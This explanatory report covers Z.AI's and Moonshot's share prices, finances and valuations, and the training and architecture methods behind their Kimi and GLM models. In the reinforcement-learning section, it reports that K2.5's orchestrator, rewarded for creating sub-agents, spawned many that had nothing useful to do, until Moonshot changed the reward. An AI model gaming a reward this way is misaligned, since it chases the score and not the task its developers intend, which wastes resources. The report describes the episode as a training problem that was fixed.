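钛媒体 goes further and cites observers who thought Z.AI was close to being a manipulated stock. Its main evidence is that trading on June 22 came to more than 600% of the float, but it calculated that figure using the float's value at January's offer price. At the June 22 closing price, the float was worth about HK$28 billion. Trading came to about a third of that, which is a lot for one day but isn't evidence of manipulation.

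A better test came on July 8, when the cornerstone investors became free to sell and the number of tradable shares more than tripled. Z.AI's shares rose 13% that day, according to 财新网's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026). Skeptics had expected a repeat of SenseTime, an AI company whose shares fell 47% on the equivalent day in 2022. Investors with nearly 70% of Z.AI's newly freed shares had said they would hold them for the long term, so the number of shares actually available to trade grew much less than the rules allowed.

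By the end of August the price was half its June 22 close. The launch of Kimi K3 contributed, cutting the price by 28% in a day, and the extra shares may have too. The small float probably made the June peak much higher, but it can't explain the whole rise, because the shares were still worth ten times the offer price after the float had grown. About 40% of the company's shares become free to trade on January 8, 2027, which will test the price again.

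### Z.AI's losses

Z.AI's results for the first half of 2026 show very fast growth and no sign of profit. These figures come mainly from 虎嗅网's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026):

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | about 191 million yuan | 954 million yuan |
| API share of revenue | about 15% | 86.5% |
| Gross margin | 50% | 26.4% |
| Research spending | about 1.59 billion yuan | 2.13 billion yuan |
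| Net loss | 2.36 billion yuan | 2.07 billion yuan |
| Adjusted net loss | 1.75 billion yuan | 1.96 billion yuan |

Z.AI's net loss narrowed while its adjusted loss widened. The adjusted figure leaves out employee share awards and changes in the book value of financial instruments, among other things. The company's losses on these instruments fell from about 430 million yuan to 22 million.

Such losses are common at startups that are about to list. Early investors often hold shares that they can make the company buy back, which count as debt in its accounts. As the company becomes more valuable, the debt grows and the company records a loss, although no cash leaves the company. The debt normally disappears at the listing, when these shares become ordinary ones. Z.AI listed on January 8, which is probably why the item almost vanished.

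Z.AI's net loss fell by about 290 million yuan because the items excluded from its adjusted loss shrank by about 500 million. The adjusted loss, which is the better guide to the business here, grew by about 210 million yuan because research spending rose by about 540 million and gross profit by only about 160 million.

The switch to the lower-margin API also reduced the overall gross margin. Z.AI's finances were still slightly better than those of MiniMax, its closest listed rival. Both had adjusted losses of around $290 million in the half-year, but MiniMax had less revenue and a gross margin of only 17.9%.

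At the end of June, Z.AI had 4 billion yuan in cash, enough to cover about a year of adjusted losses at that pace. July's share sale brought in roughly 27 billion yuan, enough for almost seven more years. The money won't last that long if spending on research and computing keeps growing.

### What the prices assume

Investors often compare AI companies by dividing their value by annual recurring revenue (ARR). At the end of August, Z.AI was worth about $71 billion, or about 44 times its August ARR of $1.6 billion. That ARR is equivalent to about $133 million (900 million yuan) a month, almost as much as the company earned in the whole first half.

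Moonshot's ARR of $1 billion in August means revenue of about $83 million that month, roughly 35 times its reported revenue for all of 2024. The same calculation for both companies and Anthropic gives:

| Company | Value | ARR | Value divided by ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.AI, June 22 | $136 billion | $1 billion (early July) | 136 |
| Z.AI, August 31 | $71 billion | $1.6 billion (August) | 44 |
| Moonshot, July | $35 billion | $300 million (June) | 117 |
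| Moonshot, October | about $50 billion | $1 billion (August) | 50 |
| Anthropic, June | $965 billion | about $47 billion | 21 |

The Anthropic figures come from 钛媒体. With the $65 billion in annual revenue that the Journal later reported, the ratio falls to about 15. Anthropic's shares now trade publicly, so its value changes daily. 每日经济新闻's *港股大模型相关个股走强 智谱涨超13%* (2026) carried a headline about a fall of more than 8% in early December.

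Investors were paying at least twice as much for a dollar of Z.AI's or Moonshot's revenue as for a dollar of Anthropic's. This can be reasonable if the smaller companies grow much faster. Z.AI's ARR rose 60% in less than two months, and its ratio fell by two-thirds over the summer, both because revenue rose and because the price fell. If Moonshot reaches its target of $2 billion in ARR by the end of 2026, its ratio would fall to 25 at the same valuation.

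But ARR is easy to overrate, because it multiplies one good month's revenue by twelve and assumes that customers will stay. By August, Z.AI's ten largest customers were making 98 times as many daily calls to its models as at the end of 2025. Losing a few of them could cut revenue sharply, though Z.AI didn't say what share they provide. The companies may also define ARR differently, and Moonshot's figures are unaudited.

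Optimists can point out that forecasts for Z.AI have been too low. In June, analysts expected revenue of about 3.1 billion yuan for 2026. If monthly revenue stayed at August's level for the rest of the year, the total would be around 6 billion. Usage also grew while Z.AI raised its prices, so the growth didn't come from discounts. Its adjusted loss per yuan of revenue fell from 9.2 yuan to 2.1 in a year. Investors who want shares in a company that mainly sells AI models have also had few choices.

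One of the skeptics' main arguments is that this scarcity will end as more AI companies list. In June, Jefferies set a target price of HK$912.55 for Z.AI, less than 40% of the market price. It argued that slipping scores on coding tests showed how easily rivals could catch up, but still advised clients to hold the shares.

The biggest question is whether API revenue can ever cover Z.AI's research. At August's pace, the company would take in about 5.4 billion yuan in half a year. With a gross margin of 24.6%, that would leave about 1.3 billion, well short of the 2.1 billion it spent on research in the first half. Monthly revenue would have to rise about another 60% to cover research alone, before sales staff and offices. Z.AI is growing so fast that this may take only a few months, but research spending and computing costs are growing too, and a price war could wipe out the margin.

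Z.AI's chairman, Liu Debing, acknowledged this risk on the August earnings call. According to Yicai Global, he said that rivals would soon erase any lead on a single ranking and that the price of a given level of intelligence would keep falling. He expected customers to pay more only for models that could do new kinds of work or do difficult work much more reliably. If he's right, Z.AI can't cut its research spending to make a profit without losing its ability to charge more.

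## How do their models do more with fewer chips?

Moonshot and Z.AI have found ways to train and run their models with less computation and memory. They and their competitors have published most of the methods, so outsiders can trace where those came from.

### Mixture of experts

In each layer of a language model, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a *feed-forward network* processes each token by itself. In large models, these networks hold most of the parameters. A mixture of experts replaces each feed-forward network with many smaller networks, called experts, and a *router* that picks a few of them for each token.

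The router has trained parameters of its own. It gives every expert a score for the current token and keeps only the few with the highest scores. The layer then adds up their outputs:

$$y = E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{top }k} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here *x* is the list of numbers for the token, E_i(x) is the output of expert *i*, and g_i is that expert's weight, which depends on its score. If the router kept two experts with scores of 0.6 and 0.2, their weights could be 0.75 and 0.25. The shared expert processes every token, so the other experts don't each have to learn the same common patterns.

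Moonshot's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) has the numbers for a real case. K2 has 61 layers. One has an ordinary feed-forward network, and the other 60 have 384 experts each, plus a shared one. The router picks eight of the 384. An expert consists of three tables of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, or about 44 million parameters, so the totals are:

- **All experts:** 60 × 385 × 44 million ≈ 1.02 trillion parameters
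- **Experts used for one token:** 60 × 9 × 44 million ≈ 23.8 billion parameters

The experts make up nearly all of K2's 1.04 trillion parameters. Each token activates 32.6 billion parameters, about 3% of the total, including attention and the other parts that every token passes through. By the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, training K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. A model of the same size that used all its parameters for every token would have needed 32 times as many.

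K2's router chooses experts anew for every token in each of 60 layers, and what an expert is good at often doesn't match any subject a person would recognize. The Journal compared the router to a head chef who sends a spaghetti order to the Italian cook (the passage is in To Vima), but that wrongly implies that one specialist answers each question.

The design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. It can also overload some chips while others wait, because operators spread the experts over many chips and the router may send most tokens to a few experts.

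Moonshot's engineers chose 384 experts for K2 after small-scale tests in which they kept eight experts active and varied the total. Adding experts always improved predictions for the same computation, but the gains shrank. To predict equally well, a model with 48 experts per active one needed about 41% less training computation than a model with eight per active one, but only about 13% less than a model with 32, the ratio in DeepSeek-V3. Most of the benefit was already in DeepSeek's design, which K2 follows closely.

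Google researchers in the United States, including Noam Shazeer, developed the basic mixture-of-experts idea. *An Empirical Study of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) is among the newer works that still cite their papers. DeepSeek's contribution was to use many small experts alongside a shared one. Wu Dao 2.0 used the design in 2021, before DeepSeek, which the Journal called one of the earliest adopters in China.

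### Shrinking the memory of a text

Attention computes three lists of numbers for every token, called the query, the key and the value. The model compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens, turns the resulting scores into weights that add up to 1, and uses these to average the values. It does this many times in parallel with different parameters, and each parallel copy is called a *head*.

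The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change as the text grows, so the software saves them instead of computing them again. This store, the *key-value cache*, grows with every token. A model with 80 layers, as many as Z.AI reports for GLM-5, might have 64 ordinary heads that each use 128 numbers per key and 128 per value. It would save 2 × 64 × 128 = 16,384 numbers per token in every layer. At two bytes per number, a text of 200,000 tokens would fill 524 gigabytes for a single user, compared with the 320 gigabytes available on the server that Tang's team designed GLM-130B for.

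One remedy, *grouped-query attention*, lets several heads share the same keys and values. DeepSeek went further in 2024 with *multi-head latent attention* (MLA), which saves a compressed summary of each token and derives the keys and values from it:

$$c = W^{\text{down}}h, \qquad k_i = W^{K}_i c, \qquad v_i = W^{V}_i c$$

The token's full list of numbers is *h*, the summary is *c*, and *i* is the number of the head. The tables marked *W* are parameters, so training finds the compression that loses the least. The software saves only the 512 numbers in *c* and 64 more that carry the token's position, 576 in all. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report by Z.AI and Tsinghua, gives the sizes for the two compressed methods:

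| Method | Numbers saved per token per layer | Cache for 200,000 tokens in 80 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention, 64 heads | 16,384 | 524 GB |
| Grouped-query attention, 8 groups | 2,048 | 66 GB |
| MLA | 576 | 18 GB |

The software can compare a query directly with the saved summaries, without rebuilding the keys. Multiplying a query by W^K c gives the same result as first transforming the query with W^K and then multiplying it by *c*, so the software only has to transform the query once. But each comparison then involves 576 numbers instead of 128, so MLA's memory savings require extra computation whenever the model generates text.

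Both companies use fewer attention heads than DeepSeek-V3, which has 128, a number that suits Nvidia's H800 chip. Z.AI cut the number of heads by a third and made each one larger, which kept the computation for training the same but reduced the computation for generating text. Moonshot gave K2 only 64 heads. Its engineers calculated that 128 would have raised the computation for a text of 128,000 tokens by 83%. But in their tests, doubling the heads improved the loss by only 0.5% to 1.2%.

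### Skipping most of the text

With MLA, the model still compares each new token with every earlier one. *DeepSeek Sparse Attention* (DSA), from 2025, skips most of these comparisons. A small component called the indexer gives each earlier token a rough relevance score. Full attention then covers only the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens, according to *GLM-5*, an Oakland University lecture on the model. That is about 1% of a 200,000-token text.

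The actual saving is much smaller than 99%, probably because the indexer still has to go through every token. Z.AI's researchers say attention computation on long texts falls by a factor of 1.5 to 2. The cache doesn't shrink, since the model may later need a token that is irrelevant now.

Z.AI first trained GLM-5 with ordinary MLA, then converted it to DSA with 1,000 warm-up steps and another 20 billion tokens of training. DeepSeek had used 943.7 billion tokens for the same conversion. On four tests with texts of 128,000 tokens, the converted GLM-5 beat the original on two and tied on one. On the fourth, HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from several passages, it scored 63.0 against the original's 66.3. The researchers called DSA "lossless by construction." That is too strong for a method that leaves most of the text out of the calculation, though the losses they measured were small.

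They also tried alternatives that need less computation on an older model with 9 billion parameters. They converted half of its layers and trained each version on another 190 billion tokens. On RULER, a test of finding and combining facts in long texts, the original scored 75.3 at 128,000 tokens. The score fell to 44.9 when every other layer could use only the most recent stretch of text, and to 69.6 when the researchers used a search to choose which layers to limit. Two versions of *linear attention*, a different method, scored 64.0 and 67.0.

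### A memory that doesn't grow

In linear attention, each head has a single table of numbers instead of a growing cache. The software updates the table with each new token's key and value, and reads from it by multiplying the query by the table. The table is the same size after a million tokens as after ten, so every new token takes the same amount of work.

All the tokens have to share this space. Suppose the table holds the value 5 under some key, and a later token has the value 8 for the same key. Adding them gives 13, which is wrong for both. The *delta rule* subtracts the old value first, so the table ends up with 8. A later design, *Gated DeltaNet*, also multiplies the whole table by a number between 0 and 1 at each step, so that old entries fade.

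Moonshot's version is called *Kimi Delta Attention* (KDA). SemiAnalysis, a research firm, explains that it replaces Gated DeltaNet's single fading rate with a separate one for each channel, or row, of the table:

$$S_t = \left(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}\right)\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,S_{t-1} + \beta_t k_t v_t^{\top}$$

*S* is the table, *k* and *v* are the new token's key and value, β sets how strongly to overwrite the old entry, and α is the list of fading rates. A row with a rate of 0.5 loses 99.9% of its content in ten tokens, while one with a rate of 0.999 keeps 99%. The model can therefore hold some information briefly and other information for a long time.

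Each head's table in Kimi K3 has 128 × 128 numbers, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. K3 has 96 heads, so one KDA layer stores about 1.6 million numbers, however long the text is. An MLA layer that saves 576 numbers per token would exceed that after about 2,700 tokens and reach 576 million after a million tokens.

Moonshot introduced KDA in *Kimi Linear* in October 2025, with a 48-billion-parameter model. About three-quarters of its layers use KDA and the rest keep full attention, which is better at recalling exact details. Based on its own tests, the Kimi team claimed that this was the first design of its kind to beat full attention in fair comparisons, on both short and long texts. Z.AI's poor results a few months later don't refute this, because Z.AI had converted a finished model, while Moonshot trained with linear attention from the start.

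KDA refines earlier methods that some of its developers had helped build. Songlin Yang and Yu Zhang co-wrote *Kimi Linear*, and *FlyWheel* (2026) also credits them with a 2024 paper on training delta-rule models efficiently. Songlin Yang developed Gated DeltaNet at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with two Nvidia researchers. Yu Zhang is presumably the Zhang Yu who later worked on Attention Residuals.

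### Muon

The other big saving is in training. An *optimizer* is the rule for turning a model's errors into changes to its parameters. For years nearly everyone used Adam or its variant AdamW, which adjust each parameter separately according to its recent history. In 2024 the American researcher Keller Jordan published Muon, which adjusts a whole table of parameters together.

This matters because the corrections for a table often point mostly in one direction. Take this small correction:

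$$M=\begin{pmatrix}5.05 & 4.95\\ 4.95 & 5.05\end{pmatrix}$$

It combines two signals. A strong one, of strength 10, changes all four numbers together. A weak one, of strength 0.1, raises the two on the diagonal and lowers the other two. Adam would change all four numbers by about the same amount at first, so the weak signal would vanish. Muon gives both signals a strength of 1, and the correction becomes

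$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The model can then also learn from rarer patterns, which the strongest ones would otherwise drown out.

Computing this exactly for a large table is slow, so Muon approximates it. It scales the table down and then applies the following formula to it five times, with *x* standing for the strength of a signal:

$$f(x) = 3.4445x - 4.775x^3 + 2.0315x^5$$

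A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one step and 0.99 after two, then bounces between about 0.7 and 1.1. That is close enough in practice. Moonshot's researchers tried ten steps, which were more exact but gave no better results.

Jordan had shown that Muon worked on small models. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su et al., 2025) showed that two changes made it work on larger ones. The team included Yang and Su Jianlin, who later thought of Attention Residuals. They found that Muon's advantage faded in longer training runs because some parameters grew too large for 16-bit numbers to represent accurately. One change was to add *weight decay*, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. Weight decay is a standard part of AdamW, but Jordan's original version of Muon had left it out.

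They also corrected the size of the changes. Muon's average change to a table with *A* rows and *B* columns is 1/√max(*A*, *B*), so large tables learn too slowly and small ones too fast. For one of K2's expert tables, with 7,168 rows, it would be about 0.012, while AdamW's changes are usually between 0.2 and 0.4. The new rule is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} - \eta\left(0.2\,\sqrt{\max(A,B)}\;O_t + \lambda W_{t-1}\right)$$

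*W* is the table of parameters, *O* is Muon's evened-out correction, η is the step size and λ is the rate of decay. The new factor brings the average change to 0.2 for tables of every shape, so Moonshot could reuse settings it had already tuned for AdamW.

In Moonshot's tests, Muon reached the same loss as AdamW with about 52% of the computation. Moonshot estimated that figure by fitting trend lines to the results of a series of models, each trained on close to the ideal amount of text for its size. Muon also needed half as much extra memory as AdamW, because it keeps one running record per parameter instead of two. The company then used Muon to train a 16-billion-parameter model called Moonlight on 5.7 trillion tokens.

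Outside tests also favor Muon, though by a smaller margin. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW on Nvidia Nemotron models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters. Muon matched or beat AdamW at the normal batch size, the amount of text a model processes between updates to its parameters. Unlike AdamW, it kept improving with larger batches, which let a company use more chips at once. However, the researchers had to keep AdamW for one type of layer.

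### The clipping in K2

In large models, Muon had the side effect of making attention scores, which come from multiplying queries by keys, keep growing. In a trial with 53 billion parameters, they soon passed 1,000. At that level, a model tends to put nearly all its weight on one token, and training can break down. Tang's team had met a similar problem with GLM-130B, before Muon existed.

The usual remedies didn't work for K2. One limits the scores after the model has computed them, but the queries and keys behind them can still grow. Another rescales the keys, but K2 uses MLA, DeepSeek's memory-saving technique, so the software never computes the keys in full when the model runs.

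Moonshot's solution, *QK-Clip*, shrinks the parameters that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, the software looks up the highest score *S* in each head. If it is above 100, the software calculates

$$\gamma = \frac{100}{S}$$

and multiplies the query and key parameters by √γ. For a score of 400, γ is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5. Both sets of parameters shrink by half, so their product falls to a quarter, and the score goes back to 100. Heads with normal scores stay as they were. Since the heads share the part of the key that carries position, the software leaves it alone and applies the whole correction to the query side.

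Moonshot called the combination MuonClip. K2's highest attention scores hit the limit of 100 early in training, then fell on their own after about 30% of the run. K2 trained on all 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, while GLM-130B, which trained on a fortieth as much text, had three late in its run.

Z.AI, which had used Muon since GLM-4.5, found another way. Its researchers noticed that Muon worked badly with MLA. On HumanEval, a programming test, a model with MLA scored 33.5 and one with grouped-query attention scored 38.5. So they split the attention tables by head and let Muon even out each part separately. This method, *Muon Split*, raised the MLA model's HumanEval score to 36.7, and the attention scores stayed stable without clipping. Z.AI said it let MLA match grouped-query attention, but MLA was still slightly behind on three of the four tests.

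Muon Split should probably count among Z.AI's inventions. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) uses the same approach and cites both GLM-5 and Kimi K3 as evidence that it works. GLM-5 came out five months before K3. But Moonshot had already mentioned treating heads separately in its 2025 paper, as a case where changes could become too large, so it may have developed the approach independently.

Good training text is scarce too, so K2's engineers also tried to get more out of each piece. They had a language model rewrite encyclopedia-style material in different styles. An early version of K2 answered 23.8% of factual questions correctly after training on the original text ten times, and 28.9% after training once on each of ten different rewrites.

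### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

K3 combines most of these methods. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for each token, according to the abstract of Moonshot's K3 technical report. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use a version of MLA. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) found in the published configuration that K3 has the same pattern of layers as the *Kimi Linear* model, at 58 times the size. Only about a quarter of the layers have a cache that grows with the length of the text, so a long text takes up roughly a quarter of the memory it would otherwise need.

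The router picks 16 of 896 experts for each token, and two shared experts process every token. K3 also compresses each token's numbers before they reach the experts, which makes the experts smaller. SemiAnalysis's overview of the model lists the compressed size as 3,584 numbers. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* identifies this compression as essentially LatentMoE, the method Nvidia uses in Nemotron 3 Ultra. To spread the work evenly, Moonshot assigns tokens according to where each score falls among all the router's scores, instead of repeatedly adjusting the router to favor underused experts.

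Attention Residuals is the one major change to the design that doesn't save anything directly. It lets later layers draw selectively on the outputs of earlier ones, whereas an ordinary model keeps only a running total of those outputs. Raschka reports that it adds about 4% overhead to training and 2% to running the model, and that it brings a small but consistent improvement in quality.

K3 doesn't use position numbers. Yang's Transformer-XL needed a new way to number tokens across segments, but KDA handles text in order and its entries fade with time, so K3 can track word order without numbering the tokens. Moonshot also trained K3 to work with parameters of about four bits each, so they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, half of what they would at one byte each.

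Moonshot says that K3 turns computation into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as K2, a figure that reflects better data and training methods as well as the new design. K3 still takes a lot of hardware to run, because Moonshot used the gain to build a bigger model. K3 uses more than three times as many parameters per token as K2, and Moonshot recommends in its announcement running it on at least 64 chips.

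The mixed design makes K3 harder to run. LMSYS (2026), which develops the serving software SGLang, notes that a server has to manage two kinds of memory, KDA's fixed tables and MLA's growing cache. Standard software for reusing computation from the beginning of a text didn't work with KDA, so Moonshot wrote its own version and contributed it to the open-source project vLLM.

In K3.1 Pro, Moonshot kept all the KDA layers and replaced the attention in the other 24 layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention. Those 24 layers now use at most 2,048 earlier positions for each token, about 0.2% of a million-token text.

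### GLM-5 and its successors

GLM-5 was about twice the size of GLM-4.5 but used only a quarter more parameters per token. Besides MLA and sparse attention, it uses small extra layers to write faster. These layers guess the next few tokens, and the full model checks the guesses in one go. DeepSeek-V3 had one such layer, trained to guess a single token ahead. Z.AI trained three layers that share the same parameters, so they take up no more memory than one. On Z.AI's private set of prompts, GLM-5 averaged 2.76 tokens per check, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

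GLM-5.3 uses a variant of sparse attention called IndexShare, according to the hosting company Vultr. The larger change came with GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller and cheaper model that Z.AI also released in 2026. Raschka worked out in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes* that 34 of its 45 layers use Moonshot's KDA and 11 use DeepSeek's MLA with sparse attention. vLLM's *GLM 5.3 Flash*, a guide to running the model, also names KDA. Z.AI's page, *GLM-5.3-Flash*, describes the mixture of "sparse and linear attention" but doesn't say that the linear part is Moonshot's.

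Z.AI added a method called IndexPool, which merges four of the indexer's entries into one. Z.AI says that, per layer, GLM-5.3-Flash needs 3.0 times less attention computation and 4.4 times less cache than GLM-5.3. Most of the memory saving comes from having a growing cache in only 11 of 45 layers, which alone reduces the cache by a factor of about 4.1. In Z.AI's comparison, GLM-5.3-Flash needed less attention computation than K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but slightly more cache than either.

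GLM-5.3-Flash also uses DeepSeek's solution to the problem that Attention Residuals addresses. The model carries four running totals from layer to layer instead of one, and limits how they mix so that the numbers can't grow out of control.

| Model | Total parameters | Active | Share active | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% | MLA |
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 3.1% | MLA |
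| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | KDA and MLA |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion | 32 billion | 9.0% | Grouped-query |
| GLM-5 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 5.4% | MLA with DSA |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 billion | 18 billion | 5.6% | KDA and MLA with DSA |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | DeepSeek's own compressed types |

### What they publish

Anyone can check the layers, experts and sizes of K2, K3 and GLM-5, because the companies released the weights and technical reports. Moonshot's K3 report is 47 pages long. Moonshot also released six engineering projects, including its code for KDA, under licenses that allow almost any use, according to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*.

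According to NVIDIA's page for K3, the model card doesn't disclose the training datasets or how Moonshot collected them. Z.AI's GLM-5 report describes how the team filtered web pages and computer code, but that isn't enough to rebuild the data. So although outsiders can confirm a model's design, they can't repeat the full training run to find out how much the design contributed to the result.

### Who took what from whom

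| Method | Where it came from | What the two companies added | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | Google; DeepSeek's version with small and shared experts | Moonshot: more experts, new balancing | Both, and DeepSeek |
| MLA | DeepSeek | Both: fewer heads | Both |
| Sparse attention (DSA) | DeepSeek | Z.AI: IndexPool | Both |
| Linear attention | Earlier research, partly at MIT and Nvidia | Moonshot: KDA | Both |
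| Muon | Keller Jordan | Moonshot: scaling and QK-Clip | Both, and DeepSeek |
| Muon by head | Z.AI, in GLM-5 | | Both, and DeepSeek |
| Attention Residuals | Moonshot | | Moonshot |

DeepSeek clearly contributed more techniques than it borrowed, at least until early 2026. In February 2026, a writer on Hugging Face discussing GLM-5 concluded that DeepSeek led in architecture, since GLM-5 had adopted DeepSeek's sparse attention and already used its training recipes.

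DeepSeek also took a technique from Moonshot. The Journal didn't name it, but it was almost certainly Muon, because *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) adopted Muon for faster and more stable training and cited both Jordan and Moonshot's paper. DeepSeek didn't need QK-Clip, and it developed its own compressed attention instead of using KDA. It reported that at a million tokens of context, V4-Pro needed 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its cache.

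By late 2026 the two companies were also borrowing from each other, or at least arriving at the same design. Z.AI combined Moonshot's linear attention with DeepSeek's sparse attention in GLM-5.3-Flash, which Z.AI called the first leading open model to do so. Moonshot's K3.1 Pro then used the same combination. Moonshot may simply have taken the obvious next step, since it already had linear attention and DeepSeek had published its sparse attention.

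The best candidates for original inventions are QK-Clip and Attention Residuals at Moonshot and Muon Split at Z.AI. KDA and the scaling of Muon refine other people's ideas, but they probably saved more computation and memory than those three did.

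## How do they train models to write code and finish long tasks?

After pretraining, a model can continue a program plausibly, but it hasn't been trained to make the program work. Moonshot and Z.AI add that training in two further stages. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate good examples of conversation, reasoning and tool use. In *reinforcement learning*, it attempts tasks, a checker scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

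### Learning from a score

A program that averages restaurant ratings might crash when a restaurant has none. The model gets the bug report, the code and a sandbox, an isolated computer where it can edit files and run commands. When it has finished, the training software runs the tests that failed because of the bug, to check that it is fixed, and tests that passed before, to check that the repair broke nothing else. The attempt scores 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

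Suppose the model tries four times. The first attempt adds a check for an empty list and passes. The second stops the crash but gets the average wrong, the third breaks another function, and the fourth never finds the right file. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25. Training subtracts the average from each reward, which leaves 0.75 for the first attempt and −0.25 for each of the others. It then makes the tokens of the first attempt more likely and those of the other three less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

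Both companies use versions of this objective, which training tries to make as large as possible:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\bigl(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)\bigr)\,\log \pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)\right]$$

Here *x* is the task, *K* is the number of attempts, r(x, y_i) is the reward for attempt y_i, r̄ is the average reward, and π_θ is the probability that a model with parameters θ gives to an attempt. Z.AI's technical reports *GLM-4.5* (2025) and *GLM-5* print the formula for training agents without the last factor. That must be shorthand, because the differences from the average reward always add up to zero. Only tokens the model wrote count in training, so the model doesn't learn to imitate test results or web pages.

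If all four attempts pass, or all four fail, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing. So it needs tasks that it solves only some of the time, and these must get harder as it improves. Z.AI tested this on a small experimental model. Halfway through training, the researchers switched to problems that the model had failed eight times out of eight but had solved at least once in 512 tries. Its scores on a mathematics competition kept rising, while those of a model that stayed on moderately difficult problems leveled off.

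### Moonshot's methods, from k1.5 to K2.5

Moonshot described its method in a 2025 report on Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model. Its later report *Kimi K2.5* (2026) keeps much of the k1.5 formula, which compares each attempt in a group with the group's average.

Moonshot had to teach K2 to use tools, but there were few recordings of people using tools step by step, so its engineers used software to generate examples. According to *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a set of reader's notes, the software first generated specifications for tools, then agents and tasks to go with them, and finally simulations of the agents at work. A simulator replaced most of the tools because it was fast and cheap. Other code ran in real sandboxes so that at least some of the examples included real results.

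K2.5 added a safeguard to the k1.5 formula. The software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them calculate slightly different probabilities, and the model also changes between the two steps. If a token had a probability of 0.1 when the model wrote it and has 0.5 now, the old attempt is a poor guide to what the current model would do. K2.5's training ignores tokens whose probability has moved too far in either direction. Moonshot found this essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls.

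Another problem was that reasoning models write too much. Moonshot had already found that a token budget for each problem made answers more concise, but models trained on tight budgets then failed to make use of extra tokens on hard problems. Its solution, *Toggle*, alternates between two training phases. In the first, a correct answer earns a reward only if it stays within the budget, but the budget applies only to problems the model already solves often enough. In the second, there is no budget. On K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, Toggle cut output by 25% to 30% with little effect on scores.

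Moonshot also reported that reinforcement learning on images improved K2.5's results on text. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge exam, rose from 84.7% to 86.4%. But Moonshot compared the model only before and after the image training, so some of the gain may have come from the extra training rather than from the images.

### Many agents at once

A single agent works through its steps in order, so a task that needs a hundred web searches takes a long time. According to the launch post on the Kimi website, K2.5 can act as an *orchestrator* that splits a task among up to 100 copies of itself, with up to 1,500 tool calls in total.

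Moonshot trained only the orchestrator and kept the sub-agents' parameters fixed. If all of them had learned together, a wrong final answer would not have shown whether the plan was bad or one of the helpers had made a mistake. The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

$$r = \lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}$$

The first part rewards the orchestrator for creating sub-agents, because otherwise it tended to end up doing everything itself. That reward also led it to create many sub-agents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that sub-agents complete. The last part scores the final result. Over the course of training, Moonshot reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so that by the end only the final result counted.

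Moonshot measured the time a task takes by its longest chain of steps. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and then starts three sub-agents that need 4, 6 and 10 steps, the count is 11. Adding a fourth sub-agent with a trivial job leaves the count at 11, but splitting the 10-step job into two 5-step jobs reduces it to 7.

On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, K2.5 scored 60.6% alone and 78.4% with the swarm. A single K2.5 agent achieved most of that gain, scoring 74.9%, when it deleted its history of tool calls each time its context filled up. On WideSearch, which asks for large collections of facts, the swarm scored 79.0% and the single agent 72.7%. The swarm was also 3 to 4.5 times faster on WideSearch, though running many agents in parallel doesn't necessarily reduce the total computation.

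The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) calls this the most openly documented industrial case it found of a trained orchestrator. Anthropic and OpenAI also offer coding tools with parallel agents, but the survey found no public evidence that they trained the coordination this way.

### Kimi K3

*Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory* reports that Moonshot trained nine separate experts for K3 with reinforcement learning, then combined them into one model. There were probably nine because Moonshot trained one for each combination of three fields and the three effort levels that users can choose from. The abstract of the K3 technical report lists the fields as general, agentic and coding work. Moonshot also trained K3 on agent tasks up to a million tokens long, using software that saves the unfinished attempt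 and the state of its sandbox.

The commentary *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* explains why Moonshot made the model so much larger at the same time. Over the previous two years, developers of open models had focused much more on reinforcement learning and long agent runs than on size, and most of their models had stayed at around a trillion parameters.

### Z.AI's experts and the slime software

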